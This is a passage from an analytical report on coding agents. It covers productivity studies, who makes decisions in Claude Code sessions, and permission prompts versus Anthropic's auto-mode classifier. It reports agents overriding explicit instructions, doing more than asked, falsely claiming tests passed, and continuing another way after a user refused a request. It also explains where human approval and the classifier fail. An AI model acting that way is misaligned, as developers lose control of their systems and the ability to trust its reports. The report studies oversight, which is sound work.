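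Neither study focused on programming. Gupta and colleagues covered finance, health care, education and law, and Rodríguez and colleagues used a general set of agent tasks. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark of security work on real software, reports refusal rates for coding, but only for agents. OpenAI's o3 model refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI and 0.37% of the time in another harness. *BountyBench* attributes the higher rate to Codex CLI's built-in instructions. If that is right, whoever writes those instructions has considerable influence over which tasks the model refuses, and a company can't safely judge an agent by how the same model behaves in chat.

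### Copilot and OpenHands with the same programmers

In April and May 2025, Chen and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled study of developers working with an agent, something neither SWE-agent nor the harness comparisons had tested. The 20 participants were students who knew Copilot but not agents. Each worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order.

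The tasks were harder than those in RealHumanEval. Some students had to gather data from the web and analyse it, for example by compiling at least 50 home sales in a Hawaiian town. Others added a feature to an existing project or fixed a bug in one. Each student got the same type of task with both assistants. The researchers chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve unaided in earlier tests, so a student who handed the whole task to it was unlikely to succeed.

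Students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. The success rate more than doubled, rising by 35 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues call a 35% increase. The difference was statistically significant, but with 20 students it amounts to roughly 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands.

OpenHands also took up less of the students' time. Those who reached a correct solution spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands. The researchers counted all the time from start to finish for Copilot, but for OpenHands they counted only the periods between the agent's runs, when the student was reading the results or writing the next message. With the agent's working time included, the OpenHands average rises to 27.9 minutes, slightly more than Copilot's.

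So students did not get correct work any sooner with the agent. It left them free for about half the time, which helps only if they have something else to do. One student complained of "just kind of sitting there". The averages cover only successful attempts, so they compare about 5 people with about 12, and the extra successes may have come on harder problems. Students solved both data-analysis problems only with the agent.

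Recordings and logs show that the agent saved students effort mainly before and after the first draft of the code. With either assistant, students usually pasted in the task description and let the model write that draft. Copilot users did this through chat rather than completion. They had to install the right version of Python and the necessary packages themselves, which took one student about eight minutes. They also ran the code and reported any errors back to the assistant. OpenHands did most of this without being asked, and students spent their time questioning and correcting it.

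In the Copilot sessions, the model's output already determined much of the method. Of the five questions, switching to the agent mainly affected who carried out the work. It also changed how students checked the work, because many asked OpenHands to run the code and explain its changes instead of doing so themselves.

Some of those students lost track of what the agent had done. One asked it whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another had not expected it to create ten files of more than a thousand lines each. In the survey afterwards, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. This result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), so it is suggestive at best. The comments offer a plausible explanation. One student said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes, and students lose that opportunity to learn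 when an agent fixes its own errors before reporting back.

The students found OpenHands less mentally demanding and felt it let them do things they could not have done before, but they leaned towards keeping Copilot as their usual assistant. As in RealHumanEval, people did not necessarily prefer the interface they did best with.

Several features of the study limit what it can show about interfaces. OpenHands always used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. In Copilot's chat, students could choose that model, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini, so some of them probably changed models when they changed assistants. Chen and colleagues considered the models similarly proficient, but such models can still perform differently on a handful of hard tasks.

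The students' inexperience makes the result harder to generalise. They knew Copilot well, which should have put OpenHands at a disadvantage. But people who use agents every day may have learned to read their output more carefully, or may have stopped reading it. Three of the four authors worked for All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands. They published their analysis scripts and reported results unfavourable to their product, but they also chose the tasks and decided what counted as the user's time.

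Students in the Copilot condition could also select agent mode in the chat panel, so the condition did not test completion and chat alone. They seem not to have relied on agent mode, since the researchers report that Copilot users always ran the code themselves.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

A trial published in 2025 had a less encouraging result. METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities of AI systems, recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects and had them provide tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two. It then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use assistants such as the code editor Cursor.

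Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though METR (2026) gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and they still believed afterwards that it had.

METR's result is compatible with Chen and colleagues'. METR compared AI with no AI, whereas Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of AI assistant. The developers in METR's trial were also working on projects they knew well, so they had less need for an assistant that could navigate the code. AI did not shorten the time from start to finish in either study. METR did not vary the interface separately from the model, so its trial can't show whether an agent would have done better than chat.

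METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
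|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates had moved towards a speed-up, but both new intervals include no effect at all. They are also hard to trust, for several reasons:

- **Who took part.** More developers refused to join because half of their tasks would have to be done without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to stay out. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.
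- **Which tasks they submitted.** Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.
- **Which tasks they finished.** Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of them.
- **How they counted hours.** Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.
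- **What they produced.** Some said that the quality of the finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI.

The first two problems probably make AI look less useful than it was, because they exclude the people and tasks with the most to gain. Becker and colleagues therefore think their figures likely understate the true speed-up. The other problems could distort the figures in either direction.

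METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes further and suggests from the new data that recent models produce "material acceleration". This may well be true, but the trial only weakly supports it. Much of the argument depends on interviews and assumptions about the missing tasks, and developers' own estimates were badly wrong in the first trial.

In an outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all the tasks in the second trial and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly withheld tasks of the latter kind, the trial would have underestimated the benefit. The submitted tasks don't show how large the effect would have been on the withheld ones.

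METR's problem with measuring time is similar to the one in the OpenHands study. The time someone spends on a task is easier to measure when they use a tool than when they use a service, because they can do other work while the service does the task. Once developers are running several agents at once, time per task may not be a useful measure of their productivity.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of AI increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. The study was observational, and early adopters may differ from other firms in ways the analysis can't remove. Still, it measures extra review work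 for colleagues, which a study of one programmer's time would miss.

### Separating the interface from the model

Between METR's two trials, developers got better models and also moved towards using agents, so the trials can't show how much each change contributed to any improvement.

Changing the model alone can make a large difference. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The students in the OpenHands study halved their active time when they changed assistants, and a difference between models could in principle produce a similar saving. However, the models in that study were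 much more alike than Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, so the agent is the more likely explanation, though not a certain one.

Keeping the model constant is difficult because interfaces and models develop together. Completion and chat call for differently trained models, which is why RealHumanEval used related pairs. For agents, Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they ran in another. Using the same model in two interfaces can therefore put one at a disadvantage, but choosing the best model for each changes the model along with the interface.

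The cleanest available test would use a current product in which chat and agent mode share a model. Programmers experienced with both would work on similar tasks in each mode, and the researchers would repeat the experiment with a weaker model. If agent mode helped only with the stronger model, the gain would depend on both the model and the interface. The researchers would also need to record how well the programmers understood the resulting code and how long their colleagues took to review it.

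The evidence so far is strongest on how an interface divides the work. An agent takes over much of the setup, testing and debugging. Comparisons that kept the model constant also show that being able to issue commands can make a model less likely to refuse. It is still uncertain whether a person gets more done overall with an agent than with the same model in chat, because none of these experiments tested that directly.

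## Claude Code sessions: which decisions people still make

Records of ordinary use can show which decisions people keep for themselves when an agent is available. They also avoid two problems with experiments, in which researchers usually choose the tasks and participants know they are being watched. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In every session, a person typed requests and read the replies. About 56% of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code, or directing other agents. In the rest, people ran or configured software, explored a project, planned changes, analysed data or wrote documents.

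### Counting decisions

Anthropic had a language model read each transcript, list the meaningful decisions in it and sort them into planning and execution. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. The model then labeled each decision as the user's or Claude's, which gave the user's share of the planning and of the execution in each session.

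On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In Anthropic's summary, people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

In the billing example, planning would include whether to correct the invoices already in the database. Execution would include which file to edit and which tests to run. Some choices could go in either group. Using Python's calendar library instead of writing out the leap-year rule is a choice of approach, but also of what code to write. It can be just as hard to say who made a decision. If the agent proposes three repairs and the user types "the second one", either could be credited. The percentages also give every decision equal weight, so a choice that affects ten thousand invoices counts the same as a choice of file.

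A typical session had about four turns, each starting with a user prompt. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude still took about eight actions per prompt. These users chose the method and left Claude to carry it out. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt.

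Using Claude Code is much like hiring a carpenter, in that users made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. But users still made a fifth of the execution decisions, which is a lot of say over how the work is done, and Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, which include deciding when the job is done.

All of this depends on how a model classified the transcripts. Anthropic checked some of the classifications against the software's automatic records. For instance, more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision, and Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human readers to check the model's classifications reliably. Outsiders can't repeat the count because the transcripts are private.

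The study also leaves out non-interactive sessions, in which a script or a schedule starts the agent and nobody is there to answer its questions. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity. Whoever wrote the script may have decided the plan in advance, but they can't change the method partway through. People therefore probably make less than 20% of the execution decisions across all use of Claude Code.

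### Novices and experts

The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a Python script must enforce.

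Experts handed over more work with each prompt. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap is associated with differences in the work itself. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its estimated value, the user's occupation and a few other factors, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more before adjustment.

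Experts' sessions also went better, although most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate:

| Share of sessions | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

A session counted as a verified success only if the model judged that the user had got what they wanted and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request, or the user saying so. The rates are low even for experts, probably because many successful sessions leave no such evidence. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

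These results may partly reflect how clearly people write. Precise directions raise a user's expertise rating, and people who write precisely may also be more likely to confirm that the work is right, which raises their success rate. Anthropic suspects a similar effect among managers, who had the highest verified success rate of any large occupational group.

A background in programming made little difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations were verified successes, against 29% for everyone else. On this evidence, Claude Code's users are more like a carpenter's customers than people using a saw. The result of using a saw depends heavily on the user's skill, but a customer's own carpentry matters much less than whether they know what shelf they need.

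### Chat and agent at the same company

Anthropic (2025) compared Claude Code with Claude.ai, the company's chat assistant, using 500,000 coding interactions from one week in April 2025, soon after Claude Code appeared. It classed 79% of Claude Code interactions and 49% of Claude.ai interactions as automation, in which the AI performs the task. It classed the rest as augmentation, in which the AI helps someone do the task or learn about it.

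"Automation" includes interactions in which the user still takes part. In 44% of Claude Code interactions, the user handed over a task and had little more to do with it. Another 36% were "feedback loops", in which Claude did the work but the user stayed involved, if only by pasting error messages back. The corresponding figures for Claude.ai were 28% and 21%. So even among early users of an agent, fewer than half of interactions were close to a full handover. By the carpenter test, pasting in an error message is a small part of the work, but it does mean the user was there to see the error.

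People may also use the two products for different jobs, in which case the gap would reflect the jobs more than the products. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report addresses this by classifying what people get from a session. On Claude.ai and Cowork, another Anthropic product, the most common results were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Explanations were less common on Claude Code.

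A model then rated from 1 to 5 how much Claude was left to decide in each session. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average. About a third of that difference came from people making different things, and the rest came from people leaving more to Claude when making the same kind of thing. Blog posts are the clearest case. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single prompt.

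The choice of model explains at most some of the gap. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, far more often than chat and Cowork sessions (54% against 10%). But among sessions that used the cheaper Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Like Copilot's design, this suggests that much of the difference between a tool and a service lies in the harness. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people who want to hand a job over may choose Claude Code. The gap might also be wider if Claude Code were compared with chat alone, because Anthropic describes Cowork sessions as increasingly long and agentic.

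### How much of the agent's code people keep

Anthropic can't see what happens to the code after a session ends, but some developers publish both their sessions and their code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from more than 700 public projects. About 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code. All the developers had installed a program that logs agent sessions and links them to commits.

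The researchers measured how much of the agents' work people kept by replaying every edit in order, labelling each line by its origin, and comparing the result with the code the developer committed. In the first release of the data, from April 2026, 44.3% of the lines written by agents were committed, compared with 59.4% in the September release. Agents may have improved, but the sample also grew from 205 projects to 707, and Claude Code's share of it fell from 85%.

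People chose not to commit about 30% of the code the agents wrote, and this made up most of the lost code. The researchers checked 100 such deletions by hand and found that the code did not reappear in any form in 92 of them. The true survival rate is probably lower than 59%, because developers who abandon a session altogether never commit its log, so the data leaves those sessions out.

A discarded line of code isn't necessarily wasted, since people often find out what they want by seeing a version they dislike. But someone had to read it and reject it, and that decision about the work leaves no trace in the finished program.

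People used the same agents in very different ways. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call vibe coding. In 25%, the person wrote all of it and used the agent to explain code, find bugs or manage versions. In those sessions, the agent was a tool in the ordinary sense, though it could have written the code. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over half in recent months.

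People kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding (65%) than when they shared the writing with it (56%). Baumann and colleagues suggest that the code may have suited the request better or that people may have looked at it less carefully. Their security scans give some support to the second explanation. Commits from vibe coding introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything.

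Even so, these users interrupted or objected to the agent's work on about half of all turns, at similar rates whether or not they wrote any code themselves. Many users corrected how the agent was doing something while keeping the same goal. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 20% for execution decisions, because an agent makes many small choices in one turn, and a user who overrules two or three of them still leaves most of the method to the agent.

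### What people and agents disagree about

Developers' objections show where this division of labour breaks down. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public projects. More than a quarter of the sessions came from the first *SWE-chat* release, so the two studies are not independent. A language model picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about it, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

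An episode could fall into more than one category:

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% | It turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% | It built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| It misreported its own work | 23% | It reported that tests had passed when they had not |
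| It wrote faulty code | 18% | Its change broke a feature that had worked |
| It misdiagnosed the problem | 12% | It blamed the cache for an error in particular files |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10% | It edited code when asked only for an explanation |
| It ran a command incorrectly | 3% | It used the wrong file path |

The most common complaint was that the agent had overridden a decision the developer had already made, while bad code ranked fourth. The second most common was that the agent had misread the request, and 44% of these misreadings followed a request that left something important open. People may make most of the planning decisions, but they don't always state them, and the agent doesn't always follow the ones they do state.

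In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleted uncommitted work. Tang and colleagues credit the developers with limiting the damage. Only 9% of the episodes reached a visible resolution in the log. Of those, the agent corrected itself unprompted in just 3%. In 91%, it fixed the problem after the developer objected, and nobody would be there to object if an agent worked on the billing program overnight.

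Agents in code editors had more than twice as many of these episodes per turn as agents in terminal windows (0.132 against 0.051). Complaints about faulty code were more common in editors. In terminals, about half of the episodes involved an agent breaking an instruction, and the damage more often reached beyond the code, such as to live websites. People tend to hand over larger jobs in a terminal, which may explain these differences, but the agents and tasks also differed.

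Complaints became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026. A growing share of them concerned agents breaking instructions or falsely reporting success, while the share concerning faulty code fell. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards code that passes tests, whereas obedience and honest reporting are harder to measure. False reports are especially awkward for a user who treats the agent as a service, because the report may be the only part of the work they read. The study would miss many errors that developers fixed by hand without complaining, so faulty code is probably more common than the table suggests.

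### Why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure

Companies often describe their use of agents by the share of their code that AI wrote. Anthropic first filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the public, in October 2026. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, Anthropic stated in an amended version that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. That figure doesn't measure how much of the work people still do.

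A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean that programmers write less, because agents also increase the total amount of code. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, then starts using an agent that adds 900 more. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she still writes 100 lines a day and has another 900 to review.

Anthropic's figures show how large this effect can be. Anthropic also says in the amended filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people still wrote 10% of that code, each engineer would be writing about 4.5 times as much by hand as they contributed in total in 2024. That is hard to believe, so either Claude's share is well above 90% or the two figures count different things. The average engineer would be writing less code than in 2024 only if people's share fell below about 2%.

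Like the shares in JetBrains' survey, Anthropic's 90% leaves out the time people spend specifying and reviewing code. Such measures can also understate the agent's contribution. In a quarter of the *SWE-chat* sessions, the agent's share of the code was zero, although it may have found the bug.

A month before the filing, Anthropic had published an estimate that comes closer to measuring the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the results for August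 2026:

- Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a general request while people supervised.
- Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.
- None of the work was fully autonomous.

Claude wrote over 90% of the code at a company that estimates Claude led about 26% of its research and development. Both figures can be true because much research involves little code, and a person can direct a project closely without writing any. People shared most of the other 74% of the work with Claude. As in the study of Claude Code sessions, the estimate came from a model assessing the company that made it.

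People's share of the planning may be shrinking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People may therefore still be making some decisions that they could hand over to Claude.

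More code also doesn't mean proportionally more progress. In October 2025, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Models have improved a great deal since then, and METR has studied the question inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, which is large but far less than 45-fold. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D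 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

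## Claude Code's permission prompts: is a person who approves supervising?

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with agents, points out that the commands an agent runs can have effects that nobody would find by reading the code afterwards. If an agent fixed a billing program's leap-year rule and also deleted last year's invoices from the database, the proposed code changes would show only the fix.

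Claude Code's original safeguard was to ask the user before each action. In 2026, Anthropic gathered evidence that users' answers gave little protection and handed most of the checking to a second model.

### Asking before each action

By default, Claude Code used to need the user's approval for every file edit and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's command line), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It did not need approval to read or search files. An agent working on the billing bug could search the project freely, but it had to wait for approval before editing the date function, running the tests, or running a script to correct the stored invoices.

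Permission prompts give the user the same veto that a programmer has over a grey autocomplete suggestion. The agent still chooses the method, but it can't take a step the user hasn't allowed. In principle, then, an agent that asks first is a tool under its user's control.

An autocomplete suggestion shows the person the whole proposed change, whereas a permission prompt shows a command, whose effect may depend on a file that the prompt doesn't display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows a script to do anything. A script called `fix_invoices.py` might correct two invoices or ten thousand. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports in that paper. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt that gave too little information to judge, with some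 overlap between the two groups.

### How people answer

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. The comparison with plans is also uneven. Users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a revision. Plans are also rarer than prompts, which can number in the hundreds a day. Still, people evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them, which fits Anthropic's finding that users make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

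Users' settings are better evidence of how they regard the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users in the terminal had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

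People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests don't necessarily trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that they may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. One practitioner refused several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

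Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) already showed users moving away from permission prompts. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, with beginners vetting each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this, since the most common one (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But interruptions would probably rise even if nobody became more vigilant, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse a step there and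 have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic plots each trend against experience, so the figures don't show whether the people who turned off the prompts are the ones interrupting. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

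An interruption also comes later than a refusal, though for most work this hardly matters. Only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from agents on its public API appeared to be irreversible, so a late objection usually means losing some time and discarding a few edits. A person or an automated system has to check irreversible actions before they run.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

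To find out whether people catch dangerous actions at the prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through the session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

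Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out what would happen to 100 such commands:

| Who stops the command | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 13 |
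| The automated check only | 76 |
| The tester only | 1 |
| Neither | 10 |

About 86 of the 100 commands would run if only a tester had to approve them, and 11 would run if only the check did. Requiring approval from both would reduce that to 10, so a reviewer as inattentive as these testers would have to answer every prompt to stop one more command than the check alone.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts, including the harmless ones, so 5% is not much better than one might expect from people who had stopped reading. That comparison is loose, since the testers were not ordinary users. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when it appeared may have been quicker to click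 from the start, which could explain part of the decline.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic designed and published the study, and it sells the product that performed better. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask can do more work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) is a blog post with the same title as the announcement. In it, Willison still accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but adds that the check would have let 11% of the commands through.

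The testers were not working on their own code. Someone responsible for a company's live billing database has far more to lose than a paid tester on a disposable machine, and might read the prompts more carefully. But people often take more care when they know they are being watched. Even at three times the testers' rate, the code's owners would catch about 41% of the commands, less than half the automated rate.

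A more serious limitation is that the experiment used plainly harmful commands, which suit an automated check. When a real agent does damage, it has often taken a reasonable request too far. In a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the original version of the check missed 17% of 52 such actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that other automated systems also missed some oversteps when a benchmark called AmPermBench tested them on deliberately ambiguous requests. People know what they meant by their own requests,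 so an attentive user has an advantage here that the experiment didn't measure.

The 89% would also mean little if the check often blocked harmless actions, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the original version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

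Two things weaken this comparison. Anthropic used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, so the percentages don't describe Claude Code sessions in general. Users also chose which mode to work in, and Anthropic was advising them to review actions themselves on high-stakes systems. Anyone who followed that advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group, so that group would show more harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

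The experiment is good evidence that most people don't check what they approve when they get a stream of routine prompts. It doesn't show that the automated check is better than a careful engineer supervising their own system. Anthropic itself calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure, and says that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

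### Auto mode

In auto mode, an automated check replaces most of the permission prompts. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions start interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The earlier system of prompts is still available as Manual mode.

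The harness sorts the agent's actions in roughly this order:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A rule can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let any program run.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder go ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, known as the classifier.

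The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad action. In the original design, it first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions that fail. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

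In the billing example, the agent could now correct the date function without review. It could run the tests once the classifier had allowed the command. The classifier should block a script that rewrote ten thousand stored invoices, because the user asked only for a fix, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent adds on its own initiative as unauthorised. If the user had asked the agent to correct those particular invoices, the classifier might allow the script.

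Auto mode mainly changes who checks the work before it takes effect, which was the fourth of the five questions that the billing bug raised. Previously, the user checked most actions, at least nominally, and now the provider's software does. This moves Claude Code towards a service. Similarly, someone who hires a carpentry firm doesn't approve each cut, because the firm's foreman stops the dangerous ones according to the firm's own rules.

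The provider also sets most of those rules and can change them. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it listed pushing code to a project's main branch among the actions to block. The current documentation lists this as allowed by default, though projects can still forbid it and users can write stricter rules of their own. On its Pro, Max and Team plans, Anthropic has stopped charging for the extra computing that the check needs, and so treats the check as part of what it supplies.

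Cursor has also announced its own automated reviewer. In the announcement, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

How much the change matters depends on what each user did before. Users who read every command give up real control when they switch to auto mode. For those who approved prompts without reading them, it replaces a mostly nominal check. In the quarter of sessions that used to start with no prompts, it adds a check, which limits the agent without reducing the user's control.

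### What is left for the person

Users can still set limits by writing rules that block certain actions in every mode. They can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions until the user lifts it. This is less secure than a written rule, because the harness shortens long conversations to save space and may drop the message that set the limit. The firmest limit is on what the agent can access, since it often acts with the permissions of the engineer who runs it. Willison has responded to the spread of auto mode by looking for ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

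Users who turn on plan mode also judge a written plan, which they can edit or send back as often as they like before any source file changes. With the billing bug, this is when they would notice that the agent intended to rewrite old invoices or had missed the payment reminders. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people use plan review as a real check, which most never did with the permission prompts.

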